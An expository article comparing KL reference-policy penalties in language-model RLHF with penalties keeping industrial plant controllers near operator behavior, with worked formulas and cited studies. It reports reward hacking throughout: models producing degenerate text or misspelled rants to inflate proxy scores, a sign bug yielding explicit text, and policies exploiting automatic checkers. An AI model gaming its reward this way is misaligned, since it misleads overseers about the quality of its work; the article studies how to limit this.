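# Keeping a learned optimizer close to familiar behavior: reference-policy penalties in plant control and language models

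## Why optimizers are held close to familiar behavior

A reference-policy penalty is a term that engineers add to a learning system's objective to keep the system near behavior they already know. Language-model developers use one in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries outputs and shifts toward those that earn a higher score. The penalty grows as the outputs become less likely under an earlier version of the model. Engineers who train controllers for industrial plants use closely related penalties, where the familiar behavior is the recorded decisions of human operators or of the older controllers those operators ran. Engineers in both fields hope that an optimizer near known behavior will stay safe and predictable.

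Data-center cooling is a mild example of an optimizer departing from familiar behavior. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a learned system that Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind put in direct control of cooling at several Google sites. Every five minutes the system reads thousands of sensors, predicts how combinations of actions would change energy use, and sends out the combination with the lowest predicted use that meets a set of safety constraints. Energy savings rose from 12 percent at launch to around 30 percent nine months later. The staff were surprised that some of the savings came from producing colder water than normal in winter, which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

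The same thing happened at two commercial facilities where Luo, Paduraru and colleagues cut energy use by about 9 and 13 percent (*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Their controller sometimes made the water that carries heat away from the chillers colder than the old rule-based controller did. The cooling towers then used more power, but the chillers used less, and the plant used less overall. Nobody reported harm at any of these sites. Still, staff have less experience of how a plant fails when it runs outside its usual range.

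In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to continue book excerpts in a positive tone. A second network, which they had trained on Amazon reviews, scored how positive each continuation was. When the researchers left out the reference-policy penalty, the model produced the same string of words whether the excerpt concerned a love affair, a quarrel or an exploded aircraft. The string ended in "easily easily easily!", and the scoring network rated such text 99.97 percent likely to be positive.

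### Policies, rewards and divergence

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a plant, the situation might be a temperature and a concentration, and the action a change in coolant flow (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*). A language model is also a policy, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or part of one. The reward is the number that training tries to increase.

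That number almost never measures exactly what the designers want, which is called the true reward. The proxy reward is the imperfect measure they optimize in its place. Ziegler and colleagues wanted cheerful, readable prose and used a classifier's score as the proxy. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that lower the true reward.

In a plant, energy use plus a list of written limits is also a proxy, though a better one than a sentiment score. A meter measures energy use directly, but low energy use is only desirable if other conditions are met, and those are hard to write down. Luo and colleagues found that a facility manager could easily tell whether something was wrong in a given situation, but could not list every such condition in advance. They ended up with 59 constraints on the controller's actions and 24 on sensor readings, and had to adjust some of these during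 the work.

Reward hacking tends to develop gradually. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a reward model, a network that predicts which of two summaries people will prefer, and then optimized several summarizers against it to different degrees. Light optimization improved the summaries, according to human judges. Heavier optimization made them worse while the predicted preference kept rising, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. One heavily optimized summarizer wrote nearly the same misspelled rant, including the phrase "pls halp", for a post about a broken fridge and another about a roommate's rent.

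The penalty discourages this drift by charging for distance from a reference policy, the familiar policy that the trained one should stay near. The usual measure of distance is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For each action, take the trained policy's probability, divide it by the reference policy's probability, and take the logarithm. Then average these logarithms over what the trained policy does:

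KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / ρ(a) )

Here π is the trained policy, ρ is the reference policy, and the sum runs over the possible actions a. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose that in some situation operators leave a fan's speed alone 90 percent of the time and lower it 10 percent of the time. A trained policy lowers it half the time. Its divergence from the operators is

0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats.

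Suppose lowering the fan earns a reward of 1 and leaving it alone earns 0. The penalty weight, usually written beta, is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat. At a weight of 0.5, three possible policies compare as follows.

| Trained policy | Expected reward | Divergence (nats) | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the operators | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Lowers the fan half the time | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
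| Always lowers the fan | 1.00 | 2.30 | −0.15 |

Of the three options, lowering the fan every time scores best without the penalty, but the compromise scores best once the penalty is applied. An engineer can also set a divergence budget, which caps the policy's total divergence over a response, an episode or a shift, and let the policy maximize its reward under that cap. If the operators had never lowered the fan, any policy that sometimes did so would have infinite divergence, because the formula would divide by zero.

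Plant engineers often replace KL divergence with a simpler measure, such as the squared difference between the controller's setting and the logged one, or with a penalty on the model's uncertainty. These serve a similar purpose, but which departures count as large can depend on the measure.

### What familiarity is worth in a control room

Automation leaves a plant's operators to notice when the automatic system goes wrong and then take over. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation erodes the abilities they need for both tasks.

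Operators need recent practice to take over a process from automatic control well. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments and have it settle quickly, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Timing and touch fade without use, so an expert who has only been watching may now be inexperienced. Operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. They also need a sense of what the process is doing. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to develop it, but an operator who must act at once on an alarm doesn't have that time.

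Monitoring is no easier. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens, so alarms are needed to detect problems, and someone must then notice when the alarms fail. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. And if managers installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, the operator has no firm basis for rejecting its decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later reading of Bainbridge's paper, notes that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking at and would be useless in a takeover.

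Bainbridge argues that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them "using methods and criteria, and at a rate, which the operator can follow", even where another method would be more efficient. This argument for giving up some performance to stay understandable could be read as supporting penalties that keep a learned controller close to what operators do.

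It supports such penalties only in part. A controller that behaves roughly as the operators did will tend to produce readings they recognize, so they may notice an unusual one. But operators who never use the controls lose their skill, no matter how humanlike the controller's actions are. The remedy also concerns how the computer reaches its decisions, whereas a divergence penalty depends only on the actions it chooses. A neural network could closely match the operators' actions through a process that no operator could follow.

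### Three jobs for one penalty

People who defend these penalties often have different benefits in mind, and evidence for one benefit may say little about another.

An optimizer's estimates are more reliable near familiar behavior. A language model in training follows a reward model, and a plant controller often follows a value estimate, which predicts the total reward that will follow from an action. Both estimates come from data about familiar behavior and can be badly wrong away from it, so an optimizer that looks for the highest estimate will tend to find overestimates. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe how these overestimates build up when a controller learns from records alone. Luo and colleagues found a related problem. The old controller followed fixed rules, so many of its settings never changed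 in the records, and networks trained on those records often made predictions without using the settings. The networks predicted the past well but gave poor guidance on what to change.

*Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (Chan, Evripidou and colleagues, 2026) tested a penalty on uncertain actions in a simulated chemical reactor. The controllers were trained on 100 recorded start-ups, in all of which the coolant stayed between 340.1 and 344.4 kelvin. Without the penalty, 13 of 15 runs failed. In those runs the controller drove the coolant to its upper limit of 400 kelvin, and the reactor overheated to more than 550 kelvin. The coolant limit was so far from the recorded data that the value estimate there had fallen back to a default, the average return in the training data. With the penalty at the strength the researchers recommend, none of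 the 15 runs failed, and even the worst had a higher return than the best recorded start-up. Penalizing uncertainty is related to penalizing divergence from recorded behavior, because uncertainty is generally smallest near that behavior. The test used one simulator with one starting state and varied only the sensor noise and the fitted model, so it is better evidence of the mechanism than of failure rates in a real plant.

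Evidence from real plants is encouraging but less conclusive. Zhan and colleagues ran a controller designed to stay close to logged actions for over 2,000 hours in a commercial data center. It improved cooling efficiency by 14 to 21 percent and broke no safety limit. In that trial, they compared it with the conventional controller, so the results don't show how much of the safety came from keeping it close to logged actions. Such trials are also scarce. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that deployment evidence for learned cooling control lags behind the algorithms.

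**Limiting harm.** An engineer who distrusts every estimate might still want the penalty to limit damage, reasoning that the operators' record is tolerable and so a policy close to theirs cannot be much worse. Chan and colleagues derive a similar bound on how far their controller can fall below past performance. The bound requires the model's error bars to hold at every state the controller visits, and they present it as a heuristic justification that guarantees nothing about the controller they built.

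A more basic weakness of KL divergence is that it doesn't account for consequences. Suppose operators take some harmful action once in a thousand decisions and the trained policy takes it once in a hundred. The divergence is about 0.014 nats, a small fraction of the divergence in the fan example. It is the same whether the action wastes a little electricity, in which case the tenfold increase hardly matters, or ruptures a vessel, in which case it matters a great deal.

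In *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022), who worked in industry at Siemens, write that practitioners distrust learned policies because they may perform worse than the policies they replace or behave in ways unfamiliar to their users. They say that staying close to a known solution makes a policy easier to trust, but acknowledge that the most trustworthy policy simply copies the old behavior and so brings no improvement.

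An optimizer can provide the other two benefits without behaving predictably, as the reactor experiment shows. At the weakest nonzero penalty that Chan and colleagues tried with their main model, no run failed, yet in the median run 42 percent of the steps in the first 20 hours lay outside the recorded data. At the recommended strength the figure was 7.5 percent. Median returns at the two settings differed by less than half a percent. Judged by outcomes, the two controllers were about equal, but an operator watching the start-up would have found the weakly penalized one much stranger. Google's cold water likewise saved energy and broke no reported limit, but it surprised the people in charge.

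For language models, the penalty does a similar job, but not quite the same one. Ziegler and colleagues asked human raters to judge only the style of a continuation and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. Text that reads normally is easier to check than gibberish, but a reader can follow every sentence and still have little idea what the model will do next.

A stronger optimizer finds more of the errors in its reward, and it also gives its owners more reason to loosen its limits. Gasparik and colleagues wrote in 2018 that Google had given up some savings by deliberately restricting its cooling system to a narrower operating range, and that this range would widen as the technology matured. The question is whether one penalty can keep estimates reliable, limit harm and keep behavior predictable as optimizers grow stronger, in both plants and language models.

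## How the KL penalty works in language-model training

Language-model developers mostly apply the penalty during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to maximize a reward learned from people's preferences. Stiennon and colleagues trained their summarizer in three stages and applied the penalty in the last one.

They first took a model that predicts the next token of general text and trained it further on Reddit posts paired with short summaries by the posters. The resulting supervised model already wrote passable summaries. They froze one copy as the reference policy and used other copies as starting points for the reward model and the policy they would optimize.

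Next they hired people to choose the better of two summaries of the same post and collected about 65,000 such choices. The reward model gives each summary y of a post x a single score, r(x, y), and the difference between two scores predicts which summary a person will choose:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

If A leads by 1 point, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 73 percent. If it leads by 5 points, the chance is more than 99 percent. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The finished reward model agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, but its scores were biased toward longer summaries. When an editor improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the improved version 76 percent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63 percent of the time.

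In the last stage the policy wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) shifted the policy in small steps toward whatever scored well. The reward for each summary was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained policy writes the whole summary y, ρ(y|x) is the same probability under the frozen supervised model, and β is the penalty weight. Averaged over the summaries the policy writes, the logarithm is the KL divergence, so training maximizes

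J(π) = average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy trying varied outputs, and it keeps those outputs similar to the ones the reward model was trained on. Variety alone does not seem to be enough, because when Ziegler and colleagues replaced the penalty with a bonus for randomness on their cheerful-prose task, the model still wrote gibberish.

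### The best policy under the penalty

For any one prompt, the policy that maximizes this objective has an exact formula. Write the objective as a sum over all possible responses:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · ln( π(y) / ρ(y) ) ]

Now construct a new policy, π*, by multiplying each response's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and dividing by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to one:

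π*(y) = ρ(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ ρ(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β · ln( π*(y)/ρ(y) ) + β · ln Z. Put this into the objective, and the reference probabilities cancel:

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is a KL divergence with a minus sign, so it is zero when the policy equals π* and negative otherwise. The best policy is therefore π*.

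Under this formula, a response that the reference policy would never produce still has zero probability, however high its reward. Two responses with equal proxy rewards keep the same relative odds as under the reference policy, even if one is a good answer and the other exploits a flaw in the reward model. Because the reward enters only as r/β, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty weight. A weight of 0.1 therefore means little without knowing the scale of the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues fixed that scale by normalizing their reward model to have a variance of 1 on the reference policy's outputs.

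Training approaches this optimum but may stop well short of it. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for a small model on the sentiment task by drawing many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them. After 2 million training continuations, the policy was still clearly below the optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) pointed out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the formula has the form of Bayes's rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and then normalizes. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, and π* is the posterior. A larger penalty weight β makes the evidence count for less.

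In this reading, as β shrinks toward zero and the penalty vanishes, the evidence overwhelms the prior, and all the probability moves to the highest-scoring response or responses. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward, and a model that always gives the single best text is usually not what anyone wants. They also doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework for this kind of training. That seems partly a matter of description, because the reinforcement-learning and Bayesian accounts lead to the same π*. For safety, the more useful implication is that an error in the reward model enters the calculation as false evidence, so even a flawless update can produce the wrong distribution.

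### Three responses and one reward error

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The supervised model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 5. The second response really is better than the first. The third is bad, with a true reward of −1, and scores 5 only because of an error in the reward model.

A penalty weight of 2 multiplies the three probabilities by exp(0), exp(0.5) and exp(2.5), which gives 0.70, 0.48 and 0.12. Dividing each by their sum, 1.30, gives the third row of the table.

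| Policy | First response | Second response | Third response | Divergence (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| β = 5 | 64.7% | 32.8% | 2.5% | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| β = 2 | 53.8% | 36.8% | 9.4% | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| β = 1 | 23.5% | 26.5% | 49.9% | 1.67 | 2.76 | −0.23 |

As the penalty weakens, the proxy reward keeps climbing, while the true reward rises slightly and then falls. At a weight of 5, the bad response stays rare, but the good response is hardly more likely than before, because the penalty depends only on how far probabilities move, not on which rewards are correct. At a weight of 2, the policy is only 0.16 nats from the reference but gives the bad response about nine times as often as the reference does. At a weight of 1, it gives the bad response half the time.

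Larger reward errors require a stronger penalty. If the reward model had scored the third response at 10, a weight of 2 would have let its probability rise to 56 percent. An exploit stays rarer than an ordinary response with a score of zero only while its score is below the penalty weight β times the logarithm of how many times rarer it was under the reference policy. Here that logarithm is ln(0.70/0.01), or 4.2, so a weight of 2 keeps the exploit rarer at scores up to about 8.5. A language model has an enormous number of possible responses, and if their reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not exponentially rare, a policy can reach a very high proxy reward at a tiny divergence with no gain in true reward.

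The penalty depends little on what the reward favors, as Ziegler and colleagues found by accident. A bug reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced incoherent text. But it also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model stayed close to natural language while optimizing for text that people rated badly. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers noticed only after training had finished.

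### Counting the penalty token by token

Developers can't list every possible response to a prompt, but they can compute the penalty for any response the model has written. A language model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the penalty for a response is the sum of the penalties for its tokens. To compute each token's penalty, the developer runs the text through both the model being trained and the reference model, then takes the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities for that token.

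Here is a made-up example from a model that is learning to write cheerful fiction.

| Token | Reference probability | Trained probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| smiled | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| at | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 |
| him | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| **Whole response** | **0.076** | **0.205** | **0.99** |

At a weight of 0.1, which Ziegler and colleagues used for summarizing news articles, the penalty would lower this response's reward by about 0.1 points, mostly because of the word "smiled". A single token or a whole response can have a negative log-ratio, but the average over everything the trained policy writes cannot be negative. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model scored only finished summaries, so the policy received the score at the last token, whereas a penalty computed this way can be applied at each token as the model writes it.

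Because the per-token amounts add up, a divergence is hard to interpret without the length of the response. For continuations of 24 tokens, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 10 nats on the sentiment task, or about 0.4 nats per token. At 10 nats, a typical continuation is about 22,000 times as likely under the trained model as under the reference. Stiennon and colleagues published samples from an over-optimized summarizer with a divergence of 250 nats. The summaries were under 48 tokens long, so the divergence was more than 5 nats per token.

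The sum also does not show where the change took place. Raising one token from a probability of 1 in 100 to near certainty adds 4.6 nats, which could be enough to turn "reject" into "approve". The same 4.6 nats spread over a long answer might amount to a slight change of tone.

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same penalty weight but different random seeds sometimes ended up with quite different divergences from the reference policy. So in some experiments they adjusted the weight during training to keep the divergence near a target. They raised the weight when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2 percent per step.

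### Where the penalty came from

The KL penalty came to language models from control theory. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) borrowed it from KL control, a branch of optimal control in which an agent maximizes reward while staying near a prior policy. They trained one network on existing melodies and froze it. A second network was then rewarded for following rules of music theory and penalized for diverging from the first. Because the researchers did not fully trust hand-written rewards, they wanted the network to learn mostly from data and the reward to correct only a few properties.

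*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the same method to chatbots. The penalized models kept to plausible language, their replies became more polite and cheerful, and people rated them higher than the unpenalized models. Later that year, Ziegler and colleagues, who cite both papers, combined the penalty with a reward model trained on human choices. Stiennon and colleagues scaled the method up in 2020.

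### Measuring over-optimization

By then it was clear that a policy could get worse while its proxy reward rose, but human judgments were too expensive to map the effect in detail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized policies against a proxy and checked the gold score along the way.

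They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence is ln n − (n−1)/n, so the best of 1,000 responses is about 6 nats from the reference. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

Best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

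Reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b, fitted separately for each method, describe how fast the true reward rises at first and how strongly over-optimization pulls it down. On the fitted curves, the true reward falls back to its starting level when the divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak for best-of-n sampling, and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

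The average reward rises with the square root of the KL divergence if rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed. For a standard deviation of σ, the closed-form optimal policy at penalty weight β raises the average reward by σ²/β and has a divergence of σ²/(2β²) from the reference policy. The gain is therefore σ · √(2 · KL), so quadrupling the divergence only doubles the gain.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data, for which its scores no longer reflect quality. This matches the second reason Stiennon and colleagues gave for the penalty. Random noise would not explain the decline. If the proxy were the true reward plus well-behaved noise, optimizing it would still increase the true reward. If that noise varied as much as the true reward, for instance, half of every proxy gain would be real. Larger proxies and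 more training data both reduced the decline, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and the curve then predicted results well up to n = 60,000.

The explicit KL penalty helped surprisingly little in reinforcement learning, where the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, not on the penalty weight. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller distance, which Gao and colleagues compare to stopping training early. At any distance, the penalized policies had higher proxy scores but no better gold scores, so the proxy overstated their quality by more. The researchers set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement-learning experiments.

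Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version, so even the runs with no explicit penalty had some restraint. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimization at a given distance, which contradicts their measurements. Lambert reports no experiment on this point, so the measured result is stronger evidence, at least for setups like theirs. Even if the penalty is only a form of early stopping, it has some practical value because it restrains the policy without anyone having to know when the true reward has peaked, though the developer still has to guess the right penalty weight.

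Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar amount of optimization, so a divergence limit that suits one method may be badly wrong for another. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, although one might expect the larger model to exploit the proxy sooner. This is mildly reassuring about stronger optimizers, but it compares only two sizes, both small by current standards. The researchers did not think their models could deliberately manipulate the proxy, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

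### What later work has found

Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train the policy on preference pairs without first fitting a reward model, and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the over-optimization curve from reinforcement learning fits these algorithms too. They used the language model GPT-4 to judge quality. Correcting for the tendency to write longer answers did not remove over-optimization and may have made it worse.

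Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data changes the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If M is the number of comparisons and K the divergence budget, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K). They prove this for a simplified model in which true rewards are normally distributed. Raising the budget beyond about log M cannot help, because the data contain too little information about which responses are better. Doubling the number of comparisons raises this limit by only about 0.7 nats.

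They tested the part of this rule about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It explained 95 to 99 percent of the variation in peak reward. For the smallest proxy, though, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the evidence for very slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact square root. They only selected or reweighted responses from the reference policy and did not train the policy further.

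If more data can support only a slightly larger budget, improving the reward may matter more than tuning the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this case, describing the KL penalty as a last-resort safeguard that limits the damage from a bad proxy reward without fixing the proxy. It also notes that some recent reasoning models were trained without a KL penalty.

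*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares the KL penalty with gradient regularization, which steers training away from solutions where small changes to the model sharply change the objective. With each method tuned separately, the KL penalty usually beat no restraint, but gradient regularization did better, especially when the reward model was weak. This is compatible with the early-stopping result, since a penalized run stays near its reference even if nobody stops it. The comparison is less encouraging for the penalty as a safeguard, because developers most need a safeguard when the reward model is weak.

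The penalty can preserve a fault that training would otherwise have reduced. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies training in which an automatic checker accepts correct answers but also some that exploit it. All accepted answers earn the same reward, so the penalty pulls the model back toward the base (reference) model's mix of correct and exploiting answers. In one experiment, training made exploits rarer than in the base model, but raising the penalty weight to 0.3 canceled that improvement and cut accuracy from 98 to 82 percent. In other settings, training raised the share of exploits far above the base model's, so a pull toward the base model would have helped.

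## How plant controllers are held near operator behavior

A plant controller that tried millions of bad valve settings would damage equipment and might injure people, whereas a language model in training can write millions of bad responses without hurting anyone. Engineers therefore often use offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from recorded data without trying actions on the real system. The data come from the plant historian, the database that stores the plant's sensor readings and control moves.

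### Learning from the plant historian

Engineers could instead train a controller in a simulator, but few plants have a good one. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (Durkin, Stolte and colleagues, 2025) points out that detailed simulators of chemical plants are slow, expensive to build and maintain, and still differ from the real process. Logged plant data also preserve skills that operators may never have written down. *HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025) explains that plants have long relied on a handful of experts for start-ups and product changes, and that many of those experts are retiring.

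A controller can improve on these records without taking any new actions. *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (2022) notes that offline learning cannot discover operations missing from the data but can combine parts of recorded ones. Suppose one shift heats a reactor quickly but overshoots the target, while another heats it slowly and settles on target. A controller could combine the first shift's heating with the second shift's settling, even though no shift did both.

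The records span long periods but cover a narrow range of operation. For one server room, Zhan and colleagues had 20 months of data, which gave them only about 180,000 samples with 108 features each. Researchers often use a million samples for much simpler benchmark tasks. The room's conventional controllers had also used only a small part of the equipment's operating range.

These gaps cause trouble because of how a value estimate learns. Write Q(s, a) for the estimated value of action a in state s. Many methods train this estimate toward a target that contains its own predictions:

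target = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the recorded reward, s′ is the state that followed, and γ is a discount factor slightly below one, which makes later rewards count for less. The maximum covers every action available in s′, including those no operator took there. Nothing in the data corrects the estimates for those actions. Some will be too high and some too low, and the maximum picks out the ones that are too high.

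Suppose five valve settings each have a true value of 10. The estimates are accurate for the two settings recorded in the historian, but are 8, 9 and 13 for the other three. Those errors average zero, but training uses the maximum estimate, 13, so it passes an overestimate of 3 back to the previous state. The same thing can happen one step earlier. If every step added an error of 3, the total overestimate would approach 27 at a discount factor of 0.9, and 297 at 0.99, the value Zhan and colleagues used.

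In ordinary reinforcement learning, the controller would try the setting that seemed worth 13, receive 10, and correct its estimate. An offline learner never gets to make that correction. According to Durkin and colleagues, larger datasets and the usual methods for stabilizing training help only slightly.

Engineers also struggle to check a new policy before they deploy it. A standard method reweights old results by the ratio of the new policy's action probabilities to the old policy's. But most industrial controllers are deterministic, meaning they always take the same action in the same situation. Bloor and colleagues explain that if a new deterministic policy would have acted differently, the old result gets a weight of zero and provides no information about the new policy.

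### Ways to restrain the optimizer

The most direct restraint is to penalize the controller for departing from what the operators did. Engineers often start with behavior cloning, which trains a model to copy the operators' recorded actions. They then train a second policy to maximize estimated reward minus a penalty for differing from the clone. Some methods skip the clone and compare the policy directly with the logged actions.

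Implicit Q-learning, which both of Durkin's teams tested, builds the restraint into the cloning step. It never asks for the value of an unrecorded action. For each state it estimates V, a level that only the better recorded actions reach. It does this by making the error count more when an action did better than V than when it did worse (nine times more in the reactor controllers of Durkin and colleagues). It then clones the operators, but gives each recorded action a weight of

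exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β )

With β at 1, an action worth 2 more than V gets about 7.4 times as much weight as an action worth exactly V. The formula for the best KL-penalized language model uses the same exponential reweighting. Here the operators are the reference policy, so an action they never took gets no weight. A large β gives plain cloning, and a small β concentrates the weight on the best recorded actions.

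Another approach is to make unfamiliar actions look worse. Conservative Q-learning, which Bloor and colleagues describe in terms of costs, adds a term to the training of the value estimate. In terms of rewards, the term is

log Σ exp( Q(s, a) ) − average of Q(s, a) over recorded actions

where the sum runs over all possible actions. Training tries to make this term small, so it pushes estimates down in general and pushes those for recorded actions back up. The downward push falls mostly on the highest estimates. If three actions have estimates of 5, 5 and 9, about 96 percent of the push lands on the 9. If operators often took that action, the upward push offsets it. If they never did, the estimate falls until the action no longer looks attractive.

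Engineers can also penalize rare combinations of state and action. The HOFLON controller uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. An autoencoder trained on plant records reconstructs familiar combinations well and unfamiliar ones badly, so its reconstruction error can serve as a penalty. Unlike a penalty on actions alone, this penalty can apply to an ordinary valve setting when the plant is in a state that operators never let it reach.

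Familiar combinations can still be bad. HOFLON's training records came from controllers with randomly chosen tunings, and some of those runs oscillated or came close to being unsafe. The autoencoder learned from those runs as well as the good ones.

### The price of a valve move

Squared distance and KL divergence look like very different penalties, but they agree in a simple case. Suppose that in some situation the operators' valve settings follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean m₀ and standard deviation σ. The trained controller's settings follow another Gaussian with mean m₁ and the same σ. For any setting a, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is

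[ (a − m₀)² − (a − m₁)² ] / (2σ²)

Averaged over the controller's own settings, the first square comes to σ² + (m₁ − m₀)² and the second to σ². Subtracting leaves

KL = (m₁ − m₀)² / (2σ²)

So the KL divergence is the squared distance between the means, divided by twice the variance.

Suppose the controller opens a valve 4 percentage points further than the operators usually do. If the operators' settings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the penalty is 16/8, or 2 nats. If the standard deviation is 4 points, the penalty for the same move is 16/32, or 0.5 nats. A limit of 2 nats would therefore let the controller move the valve up to 4 points from the usual setting when the operators are more consistent, and up to 8 points when they are less consistent.

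The optimizer has more freedom when operators are inconsistent. This is reasonable if they have used a wide range of settings without trouble, because the records then contain evidence about all of those settings. But the variation might come from two shifts with different habits, or from operators responding to something that no sensor recorded. In those cases, a setting that was fine for one shift or on one day may be wrong now.

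The opposite problem arises when operators hardly ever touch a setting. With a standard deviation of 0.1 points, a 4-point move gives a divergence of 800 nats. A fully deterministic controller has no spread, so any departure from it gives infinite divergence. Plain squared distance stays finite, which is a practical reason to use it. It amounts to KL divergence with one assumed spread for every situation. It doesn't relax the penalty where operators are inconsistent, but it also penalizes a 4-point move equally whether operators hold that valve nearly still or move it freely.

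When a controller has many settings that vary independently, their penalties add up. Zhan and colleagues' controller had 22 settings in its larger server room. Moving each by one standard deviation would incur a penalty of 11 nats, even though no single setting would look unusual. Moving just one setting by 4.7 standard deviations, which operators would almost never do, would incur the same penalty.

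### A dial between imitation and optimization

Engineers can't easily tell in advance how strong the penalty should be, because testing a policy properly means running it on the plant. LION (Learning in Interactive Offline Environments), a method by Swazinna and colleagues, trains a single policy that covers every penalty strength and lets the person in charge of the plant choose the strength by setting a parameter, λ.

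The researchers first train a clone of the recorded policy by minimizing squared error. They then train four models of the plant's dynamics, each of which predicts upcoming states and rewards from the recent past. The clone and the models stay fixed while the researchers train the new policy.

Each round of policy training draws a starting state from the records and a value of λ between 0 and 1. The policy receives both and chooses an action. All four models predict the resulting reward, and training uses the lowest prediction, together with the next state from the same model. This repeats for 100 simulated steps. The score for each step is

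λ · (lowest predicted reward) − (1 − λ) · (policy's action − clone's action)²

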